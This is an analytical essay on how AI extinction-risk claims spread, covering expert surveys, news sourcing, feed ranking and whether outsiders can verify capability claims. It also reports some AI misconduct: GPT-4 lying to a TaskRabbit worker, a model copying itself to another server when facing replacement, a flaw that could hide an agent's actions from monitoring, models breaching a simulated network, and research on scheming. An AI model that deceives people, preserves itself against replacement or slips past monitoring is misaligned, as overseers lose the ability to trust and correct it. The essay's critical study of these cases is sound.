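Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* describes how the claim spread. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin cited the survey three times in their video *The AI Dilemma*. They repeated the claim in a New York Times essay they wrote with the historian Yuval Harari, and the physicist Max Tegmark made it in Time. Harris also posted a picture of a crashed aeroplane with the words "50% thought there was a 10% chance EVERYONE DIES."

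AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) included three questions about such outcomes. The first, meant for all respondents, was about the long-run effect of machines that outperform people at every task. Respondents divided 100 percent among five outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Of the 559 who answered, 48 percent gave that outcome at least 10 percent, and a quarter gave it zero. The second question, about AI causing extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", drew 149 answers with a median of 5 percent. The third, about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, drew 162 answers with a median of 10 percent.

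Weiss-Blatt objected that only a fifth of the respondents had answered each extinction question. She quoted the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who had counted just 81 people giving 10 percent or more. AI Impacts had deliberately put each question to a random subset of respondents, to fit in more questions without making the survey longer, so the low numbers don't mean that most people skipped the questions. Mitchell's 81 people are exactly half of the 162 who answered the question about control. They can't all have come from the other group, because its 149 members gave a median answer of 5 percent, so at most 74 of them could have said 10 percent or more.

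A random sample of 162 has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, which is precise enough for a rough estimate. But the sample represents only the people who replied, and five in six of those contacted did not. The popular version of the claim also changed the question, counting respondents who feared that humanity would survive but be disempowered as people who thought everyone would die. It would have been fair to say that about half of the researchers who answered saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something comparably bad.

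### Five percent or 14.4 percent

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 with authors from six publication venues. About 15 percent of those invited, 2,778 people, took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported both surveys in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025. The results of the second survey had been circulating since January 2024, so Noah Smith and others call it a 2024 survey. The paper's earlier version, from 2024, has the fullest figures.

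| Outcome in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no date | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, because people cannot control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

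The median of 5 percent and the mean of 14.4 percent describe the 655 people who answered the 100-year question, not all 2,778 participants. A few high answers can pull the mean far above the median. For example, if five researchers answered 0, 2, 5, 15 and 50 percent, the median (the middle answer) would be 5 percent and the mean would be 14.4 percent. If the highest answer were 90 percent instead of 50, the mean would rise to 22.4 percent and the median would stay at 5 percent.

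Both figures are valid. The median describes a typical respondent. The mean gives the overall chance of catastrophe for someone who thinks each of the five respondents is equally likely to be right. Bates warns in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that means are misleading when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Writers can quote the mean to alarm readers or the median to calm them.

Extinction through loss of control also has a higher median in the table than extinction from AI in general, which is contradictory because the first is only one way the second could happen. AI Impacts saw the same pattern in 2022 and suggested that it might have arisen by chance, or because people tend to find a more specific story more believable. Chance alone is a less likely explanation now that the pattern has recurred in larger groups. But the medians exaggerate the gap. The share of people answering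 at least 10 percent was 47 percent for AI in general and 51 percent for loss of control. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, that difference was enough to move the median from 5 to 10 percent.

News reports added errors. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* called the 5 percent median a mean. Gizmodo reported "a 5% chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", which leaves out disempowerment and gives the wrong median for the question about control. The paper also has an error in one sentence, where Grace and colleagues write that up to 51 percent of respondents gave a chance "greater than 10%". They must mean at least 10 percent, because no more than half the answers can lie above a median of 10.

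Critics also question who answers such surveys. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation. In *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she told Scientific American that the respondents might be mostly junior people, or people keen to have their voices heard. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the answers about extremely bad outcomes. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it, so few people can have quit because they objected to the questions.

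Selection can strongly affect results when an event attracts people who are already interested. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked a Harvard audience nearly the same question before a talk, and the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. The question had changed slightly and AI had advanced since 2023, but the audience had also chosen to attend.

As further evidence against selection, AI Impacts points out that respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of superhuman machines gave the same median, 5 percent. This suggests that committed worriers did not produce the result. It also raises the possibility that people say 5 percent when they think something is unlikely but don't want to rule it out. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI researchers knew little about basic AI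 safety concepts, so their estimates, high or low, may be poorly informed.

The format of a question can matter even more. In an experiment that AI Impacts describes, researchers showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than those to the ordinary question. Grace replies that nobody seems to have reproduced this result, and that someone who believes in a tiny chance would be more likely to write 0 or 1 percent than 5.

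### Belief and plausibility

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), thinks the trouble with extinction percentages comes from using one number for several purposes. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes two other numbers: belief, which measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim, and plausibility, which measures how much is left after subtracting the evidence against it.

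Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You know of one star, so your belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the plausibility is 4/6. If you had to give a probability, you might assume that the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen and say 1/3.

The same method works for AI. Suppose an expert assigns 0.05 of the weight of her evidence to catastrophe, 0.40 to no catastrophe, and the remaining 0.55 to ignorance. Her belief in catastrophe is 0.05, and its plausibility is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. Lohn leaves out the ignorance to get a probability of 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or about 0.11. If she told a legislator only that her p(doom) was 11 percent, he could not tell that she had assigned more than half the weight to ignorance.

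Separating belief in catastrophe from belief in no catastrophe can show where people disagree. In one study, a group of sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 percent and a worried group put it at 25 percent, 250 times as high. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005. If the sceptics committed 0.4995 to no catastrophe, their probability would be 0.0005 / 0.5, or 0.1 percent. If the worried group committed only 0.0015, theirs would be 0.0005 / 0.002, or 25 percent. The groups would then agree on the evidence for catastrophe and could focus on the evidence against it. To find out whether this is the case, Lohn wants policymakers to ask experts for the strength of the evidence on each side as well as a probability.

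The new numbers are still guesses, as Lohn admits, and experts have had less practice at making them. They are also harder to combine. Suppose two experts working from independent evidence claim no ignorance, and assign 0.15 and 0.20 to catastrophe and the rest to no catastrophe. Multiplying gives 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe, 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe, and 0.29 for conflict. One standard rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which makes both belief and plausibility about 0.04. Another treats the conflict as ignorance, which makes belief 0.03 and plausibility 0.32. The choice of rule changes the plausibility about eightfold here, although the two rules give similar answers when the experts admit to a lot of ignorance.

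Reporting belief and plausibility separately also makes decisions harder. A safety law might be justified if the chance of catastrophe were 60 percent but not if it were 5 percent. An expert who reports a belief of 0.05 and a plausibility of 0.60 is more honest about what she knows, but she has not told the legislature which figure to assume when it votes.

Plausibility numbers could also make amplification worse. They are high for anything that nobody has much evidence against, including dangers that nobody has studied. Lohn expects some "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" for AI and thinks they might prompt stronger policy. A headline saying that an expert finds an AI catastrophe "60 percent plausible" would be accurate, but many readers would probably take it to mean 60 percent likely, which is more than five times the probability the expert would have given.

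## Whether newsrooms and social platforms favour alarm

The three views of AI warnings predict different news coverage. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a paper that opposes strict regulation, expresses the view that the warnings are inflated when it says existential risk "gets most of the attention", a claim that can be checked by counting stories. If the warnings came late, we would expect everyday coverage to rarely mention extinction and mostly repeat the industry's optimism. If the concern is real but badly expressed, we would expect news reports to leave out the conditions attached to estimates, and few reporters to ask how the estimates were made.

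More than one of these claims could be true, since a newspaper might seldom mention extinction but exaggerate when it does. Counting articles cannot show what share of coverage would be right, because that depends on how large the danger is.

### Whom reporters call

Reporters have long relied heavily on the companies that sell AI for information about it. The Reuters Institute's 2018 study *An Industry-Led Debate* examined eight months of AI coverage in six British outlets. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that nearly 60 percent of the articles in that study were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements, and that 33 percent of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. It also cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage of AI was largely positive.

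The pattern continued after ChatGPT's release. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) examined the New York Times from January to March 2024 and found that 67 percent of the people it quoted on AI worked in commercial technology. The newspaper usually relied on industry insiders to explain what a system could do, and tended to present academics and campaigners as sceptics.

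An article's tone is correlated with its choice of sources. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) analysed 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal in the year to June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. They recorded whether each article focused more on benefits or drawbacks, and whether the people it cited had a stake in the AI product it discussed. They counted university researchers describing their own systems as having a stake.

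| Sources cited | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |
| At least one former company employee | 32 | 31% | 56% |

The table shows that the tone of coverage is closely associated with the choice of sources. It doesn't prove that sources set the tone, because a reporter planning a critical article may look for critics. Newsrooms that rely on insiders produce favourable coverage while insiders are hopeful, and can produce alarming coverage once some insiders are afraid. A newsroom could therefore have moved from optimism to alarm in September 2026 without changing how it chose its sources.

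Reporters seldom pressed those insiders for evidence. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* attributes this to an assumption that the people making the technology must know best. When Geoffrey Hinton endorsed Hubinger's estimate on the BBC's Newsnight, the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied "Wow. Oh my god." She could have asked Hinton what he had observed that supported a figure of 10 percent rather than 1 percent.

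Time is probably part of the reason newsrooms repeat alarming forecasts. A reporter can confirm within minutes that a researcher gave an estimate, but might need weeks to examine the grounds for it. The estimate is also news whether or not it is sound. After the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, the Columbia Journalism Review suggested that the experts' debate itself would "at least seem to make AI an existential question". A journalist who follows that reasoning can report the debate accurately without finding out which side has the better case.

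### How an estimate becomes a headline

Hubinger prefaced his estimate for the next decade with "I personally think", in a post that Science and Culture's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026) quotes via Wired. The headline of The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) shortens the ten years to fewer than four. The article then puts the chance of everyone dying before the next football World Cup at more than 10 percent. This exaggerates his estimate even more than paddo's summary does by changing the period to "this decade".

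The headline also leaves out "I personally think". Most of the article is sceptical, and it includes an interview with the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, who says that predictions are guesses, not facts. Someone who scrolled past the headline would have seen the alarming claim without any of these doubts.

Headlines can shorten a claim without strengthening it. Wired's headline "Why So Many AI Researchers Think the Machines Could Kill Everyone" keeps both "think" and "could", and Gizmodo put Coxon's words in quotation marks. *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026) accuses the press of telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody, but neither claim appears in these headlines. They are only a few examples, and a fair test would compare a random sample of headlines with the statements they report.

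### What share of coverage concerns extinction

The largest count contradicts the claim that existential risk gets most of the attention. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, dated January 2022 to October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o, which identified 16,312 of them as reporting negative effects of AI, summarised those effects and sorted them into categories.

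| Type of risk or harm | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Economic, including job losses | 25.3% |
| Deception and manipulation, especially in politics | 18.5% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and emotional harm | 14.2% |
| Privacy | 13.6% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Unsafe content, such as abuse and sexual images | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
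| Environmental | 1.9% |

An article could count in several rows. The existential row contains about 1,180 articles, less than 3 percent of all the AI articles collected.

GPT-4o's labels often differed from those of the human coders. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false finds and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.60. Allaham and colleagues therefore reported only the broad categories in which GPT-4o had found at least 70 percent of the cases the coders had marked. Even if it missed 30 percent of the articles about existential risk and all those it found were correct, the true share would be about 10 percent (7.2 / 0.7), still far below the share for economic harm.

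But some articles get more readers than others. A Guardian writer reported in 2023 that a piece on the worst cases for AI had drawn five times as many readers as one on the best cases, according to *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, an essay by Nirit Weiss-Blatt in Freethink. If every article on existential risk had five times the readers of any other article about AI's harms, those articles, 7.2 percent of the total, would get 28 percent of the reading. That is much more than their share of articles, though still not "most of the attention". The multiplier comes from a single pair of articles, so the calculation only illustrates how much a count of articles could miss.

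The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, so the sample probably underrepresents many subscription newspapers. It also ends almost two years before Coxon resigned.

Coverage varies with an outlet's politics. Existential risk appeared in 9.1 percent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8 percent of those from left-leaning ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, suggests that the outlets also mean different things by AI safety. It covers 12,385 articles from six countries about AI harms, 7,893 of them American. In writing about safety failures, right-leaning American outlets focused on AI wiping out humanity or escaping control, while left-leaning ones focused on chatbots with weak safeguards. Only about 460 of the American articles came from right-leaning outlets.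 Both papers also draw on the same news database and period, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

The same paper found that the mix of ordinary harms varied considerably by country. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 45 percent of the South African articles but 25 percent of the Israeli ones. None of its seven categories is reserved for extinction, which falls under the safety and limitations of AI systems, together with ordinary malfunctions. Using the 20 percent of American articles in that category as a measure of doom coverage would therefore greatly overstate it.

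The South Korean study of news and reader comments also found little sign that alarm dominated. None of the six largest news topics was a danger, although together they made up only 12 percent of the sentences. Kim and Jung then compared the language of each topic with descriptions of 22 known risks. The closest match in the news was cybersecurity, with a similarity score of 0.58 on a scale where 1 means identical, and the closest in the comments was misuse, with a score of 0.51. Extinction was not among the 22 risks, so the comparison could not have detected it.

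The comments are also an imperfect record of what the public thought, because Kim and Jung collected only the ten on each article with the most likes minus dislikes. This would have excluded unpopular comments, whether they expressed fear of extinction or reassurance.

The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* gives some support to the third view, that a real concern is badly expressed. It describes a study of leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. Journalists often compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change, and treated its arrival as inevitable but its course as uncertain. João Magalhães, one of the researchers, rejects the charge that journalists systematically hyped AI. He thinks they instead served technology companies by giving too little space to people who wanted to resist how the companies were developing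 and introducing it.

### The decline after 2023

Stories about AI and extinction were uncommon for a long time. A University of Nottingham blog post reports that a search of a news archive found just over 2,000 English-language articles on AI and existential risk between 2005 and 2023, with a marked rise from about 2017. Warnings became common in headlines in early 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. Freethink cites an analysis of British headlines from those months in which only 13 percent were about positive uses of AI.

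Observers with opposite aims agree that the alarm then faded. In Techdirt's *2024* (2024), a critic's review of the year, AI panic "reached a peak and then fell down". A researcher who thinks extreme risks are neglected wrote in a funding proposal on Manifund that they had lost prominence since 2023. Their agreement makes a decline more believable, but neither gives a count. The count by Allaham and colleagues pools nearly three years, so it does not show whether alarm declined.

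The share of AI articles that warn of extinction can fall while the number of warnings stays the same. If a newspaper published 20 articles on extinction among 200 about AI one year, and 20 among 400 the next, the share would halve. Weiss-Blatt also argues in Freethink that campaigners had stopped talking about "human extinction" and started talking about national security and "catastrophic dual-use" technology. Anyone searching only for the old phrases would mistake that change of vocabulary for a fall in concern.

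The decline counts against the idea that newsrooms always reward alarm, since their commercial incentives were presumably much the same in 2024 as in 2023. News events may explain the decline better. Reporters had the extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit to write about in 2023, and Coxon's resignation in 2026. This pattern partly fits the complaint that the warnings came late, because a danger that grows steadily produces few events to report.

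### Whether alarming words win readers

Randomised tests show that negative words make readers slightly more likely to click on a headline. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) used the archive of Upworthy, a website that had randomly shown visitors different headlines for the same story. The archive held about 105,000 headline versions, which had drawn 5.7 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, or about 23 more clicks for every 1,000 the headline would otherwise have drawn.

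An increase of 2.3 percent per negative word is far too small to explain the Guardian's fivefold difference in readers, which would take about 70 extra negative words. The two Guardian pieces differed in content as well as headline, so the subject may have drawn the larger audience.

The headlines came from general news between 2013 and 2015, not from coverage of AI. Words expressing sadness increased clicks and words expressing fear reduced them, in each case by less than 1 percent. Warnings about extinction appeal mainly to fear, so this experiment doesn't support the idea that "AI could kill us all" would win readers simply because it is frightening, although the novelty or size of the claim might still attract them.

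Evidence specific to AI is weaker. Kim and Jung cite Schwarz's analysis of 501 of the most-viewed YouTube videos about AI, in which videos that stressed a threat to society drew more views and comments. Well-known channels may have been more likely to make such videos, which could explain the difference, and the sample leaves out frightening videos that few people watched. A better test would show some viewers a video with an alarming title and others the same video with a neutral one, as Upworthy did with its stories.

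### How a platform ranks a post

A newsroom has editors who choose what to feature. On a platform such as X, software makes most of those choices separately for each user. When the platform was still called Twitter, in 2023, the company published much of its ranking code, which works roughly as follows:

1. **Gathering candidates.** The software collects about 1,500 recent posts, roughly half from accounts the user follows and half from others.
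2. **Predicting engagement.** A model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely the user is to like, repost or reply to each post.
3. **Scoring.** The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. In April 2023 the weights were 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. A report of abuse had a weight of −369.
4. **Display.** Posts with high scores appear near the top, after filters that, for example, limit how many come from one author.
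5. **Feedback.** The new reactions inform later predictions, which can bring the post to more people.

Suppose a user has a 4 percent chance of liking a calm post about AI, a 1 percent chance of reposting it and a 0.2 percent chance of replying. Its score is 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 + 0.002 × 13.5 = 0.057. An alarming post has a 2 percent chance of a like, the same 1 percent chance of a repost and a 1 percent chance of a reply. Its score is 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.155, nearly three times as high, although the user is half as likely to like it.

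The score is the same whether the reply is "this is terrifying" or "this is nonsense". Code that X released in January 2026 also predicts whether a user will quote a post, which means sharing it with a comment attached. Someone who quotes a warning to mock it therefore counts as interested in it and also shows it to their own followers, so critics of a forecast can help spread it.

Other reactions can cancel the advantage. If the alarming post also had a 0.03 percent chance of provoking a report, its score would fall by 0.11 to about 0.044, below that of the calm post. The formula has no term for fear or accuracy, so whether it favours alarming posts about AI depends on how people react to them. X may have changed the weights since 2023.

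### Experiments with social media feeds

The best evidence on what engagement ranking promotes comes from politics. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the posts that Twitter's software ranked highest for each of about 800 users in February 2023 with the latest posts from the accounts those users followed. Of the political posts the software chose, 62 percent expressed anger and 46 percent expressed hostility to the other political side, against 52 and 38 percent in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political posts the software picked, so engagement was a poor guide to what they wanted to see.

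Changing the order of posts can also change how people feel. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US election campaign. For ten days, a browser extension moved posts hostile to democracy or to the other party up or down in users' feeds. Users who saw fewer of these posts warmed towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and users who saw more cooled by a similar amount.

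Larger changes to feeds have had mixed results. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found that turning X's ranking on for seven weeks made some users' views more conservative, but turning it off did not move views back. One explanation is that the ranked feed had led people to follow new accounts, whose posts they kept seeing after it was turned off.

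None of these experiments concerned AI, and their results may not carry over to it, because political anger usually targets the other party, whereas people in both parties fear AI. If the results do carry over, the effect on any one reader's feed would be modest, since the rise from 52 to 62 percent is an increase of about a fifth. But a small advantage can compound over several rounds of sharing into a much larger audience.

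### What nobody has measured

X has not published figures showing how many views of Coxon's first post came from its recommendations, from his followers or from links in news stories. Without them, nobody can tell how much of the post's reach came from X's software and how much from the public's own interest. Researchers have also given little attention to how people encounter claims about AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60 percent relied on surveys, while 4.4 percent analysed social media and 3.2 percent analysed news.

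The method Milli and colleagues used to compare political posts would also work for posts about AI. Researchers would record what the same people see about AI in a ranked feed and in a chronological one. Coders who did not know which feed a post came from would judge how alarming it was and, separately, whether its factual claims were accurate. If ranking raised the share of alarming posts from 10 to 12 percent, researchers would need at least 3,800 AI posts from each feed to detect the difference, and more in practice because posts shown to one person tend to resemble one another.

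The comparison must code accuracy separately from alarm. If ranking promoted accurate and inaccurate warnings equally, platforms would favour alarm but not error. If it promoted only the inaccurate ones, the case that AI danger is inflated would be much stronger. Ranking might also promote confident reassurance as much as confident alarm, in which case the bias would be towards certainty. X could run the comparison on its own logs from September 2026, and European Union law lets approved researchers request such data from large platforms.

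Newsrooms could test headlines about AI the way Upworthy tested its own. An editor could randomly show readers one of two headlines for the same article, either "AI could kill us all, researcher warns" or "Researcher puts risk of AI catastrophe above 10 percent over ten years", and count the clicks. The editor could also ask both those who clicked and those who saw only the headline what they thought the researcher had claimed, to learn how much of the probability and time frame they had taken in.

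## Whether outsiders can check claims about what AI systems can do

People can't rate a post about AI for accuracy unless they can check its claims, and often only the company that built the system can do so. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator, GPT-2, but withheld the full version, saying people might use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. News outlets ran headlines calling it too dangerous to release. Outsiders could test only a version less than a tenth of the size, so most of what they knew about the full version came from samples OpenAI had published.

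In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University released their own replica of GPT-2. In November OpenAI released the full original and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. That doesn't prove OpenAI was wrong to withhold the model in February, when it could not have known how people would use it. After the release, anyone could see that GPT-2 wrote fluent paragraphs but soon drifted off topic. By then people had been arguing about its abilities for most of a year, and most of them had been unable to run it.

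### Why so few people can check

Claims about unreleased models are still hard for outsiders to check. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, Anthropic claimed in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, some of them decades old. The company kept the model from the public and let selected technology firms use it to find and fix flaws. It had a good reason for secrecy, because details of an unrepaired flaw help attackers, but readers had to take the number on trust. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, then ran its own challenges and called Mythos Preview "a step up over previous frontier models". This supports the claim that the model was unusually capable, but doesn't confirm that it found thousands of flaws.

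Published results may leave out the conditions that produced them. The historian Yuval Harari has often told the story of how GPT-4, unable to solve a CAPTCHA, hired a human through TaskRabbit and falsely claimed to be visually impaired. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) quotes the testers' prompt, which told the model to hire a human and mentioned that it already had a TaskRabbit account. The testers also gave it a false name and a credit card. OpenAI left all this out of its system card, the document describing the model's training and testing. GPT-4 still seems to have come up with the lie itself, so the episode is some evidence that it could mislead a person, but not that it thought of hiring one.

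Quanta makes a similar complaint about Geoffrey Hinton, who told a London audience that a chatbot facing replacement had copied itself to another server. In transcripts from the testing group Apollo Research, people told the model to pursue its goal "at all cost" and showed it how to make the copy. Hinton replied that his source was a system card from Anthropic, so Quanta may have checked his story against a different experiment. A listener at the lecture could not have determined whether his account was accurate.

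The tools and computing budget that testers allow can also change a result. AISI tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long human experts would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI had cut the estimate to 4.7 months by February, and that newer models then exceeded that trend too. Starting from one-hour tasks, a year of growth would lead to 2.8-hour tasks at the slower rate and 5.9-hour tasks at the faster one. Both estimates depend on how much text the model may process in an attempt. AISI's February estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

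The test questions may also have been in a model's training data. If a model has memorised the answers to 30 of 100 questions and can solve half of the rest, it will score 65, but it would score only about 50 on new questions. Outsiders rarely have the training data, so they can't check it for test questions. Testers can write new questions and keep them secret, but then nobody else can check the questions for mistakes.

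Comparisons of AI systems with people often lack measurements of how people perform on the same task. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete a simulated attack that Mythos Preview completed in 3 of 10 attempts. To measure that time, AISI would have to pay experts to try the same simulation under the same rules, and count the ones who gave up.

The testers best placed to overcome these problems need the companies' cooperation. In the summer of 2026, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent a researcher into OpenAI for a three-week trial. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an AI agent's actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could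 remove sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it removed. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. The arrangement let the evaluators publish embarrassing findings, but the public can't tell whether the full report contains worse ones.

### The Astra test and its conditions

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) makes a capability claim with unusually full disclosure. Zero Energy is a simulated network belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive research. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, it contains no deliberate weakness for models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in a row are unlikely to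 be luck, since a model with a true success rate below 78 percent would achieve them less than one time in 20.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the test. So this was a case in which experts had underestimated a capability. Four conditions limit what the result means for real companies:

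- **The network was simulated.** It was small and had no real users or cloud services. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes AISI's comment that such a network is unusual today.
- **The safeguards were off.** Members of the public use a version that refuses many requests for help with hacking. In a company test of attempts to get round those refusals, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, which means that about one in twelve got through.
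- **Nobody was defending the network.** Automated protection was running, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. The test therefore could not show whether the models would have escaped a competent security team.
- **A setup error gave the models extra access.** They had no login credentials, but they could reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of reach at the start. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this as "a position of assumed compromise".

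The setup error makes the result better evidence of what the models can do once inside a network than of whether they can get in. However, the error probably does not explain the difference between models. It was in the simulated network, so GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed.

Other conditions made the test harder than some real attacks. AISI wrote that its findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and it thinks better tools, more money or a human guide could improve the results. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, 29 times the limit AISI used for its February trend, so the model might have failed under that limit. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports that Britain's National Cyber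 Security Centre (NCSC) also thought the simulated network was probably better protected than many real ones.

The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but he told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The condition about safeguards may not hold for long. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI thinks comparable abilities may appear in 2027 in open-weight models, which people can download and run without the developer's controls.

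Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) includes all four conditions in its opening paragraph. Other accounts left some of them out.

| Account | Simulated network | Safeguards off | No active defenders | Extra access from setup error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Help Net Security | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fakti.bg | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
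| The Jakarta Post | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| UNIAN | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Engadget | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mathur | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Three of the seven articles left out the setup error, the condition that most changes what the test measured. Engadget, for instance, wrote that the model "broke in on the first try". Seven is too few to show how the press generally behaves, but the pattern makes sense because a reporter can mention a simulation in one word but needs a sentence or two to explain the setup error.

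Headlines left out more detail. Benchmark.pl's *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* (2026) means "ChatGPT broke British security in 5 hours. Experts spent months building it", which sounds like an attack on the country. Five hours was the fastest run, and the median, which The Jakarta Post left out, was 15.4 hours. Several outlets compared the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the network, but building a network is a different task from breaking into one, so the comparison can't replace a human baseline. Mathur understated the difficulty by calling the network "weakly defended", a description AISI had used for its easier test in April.

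A second tester also found a large improvement, though a less dramatic one than AISI did. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model solved 39 percent of the firm's "Hard" challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" class. How far the improvement would carry over to a defended company is uncertain. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a June case study by the British government's DSIT and NCSC, warns that high benchmark scores do not necessarily translate into finding and fixing real flaws.

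### What ape-language research suggests about AI scheming

The Astra test measured what models can do when told to attack. Forecasts of lost control also depend on propensity, meaning what models tend to do without such an instruction. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI, examined research on "scheming", in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It argued that this research was repeating mistakes that had caused an earlier field to fail.

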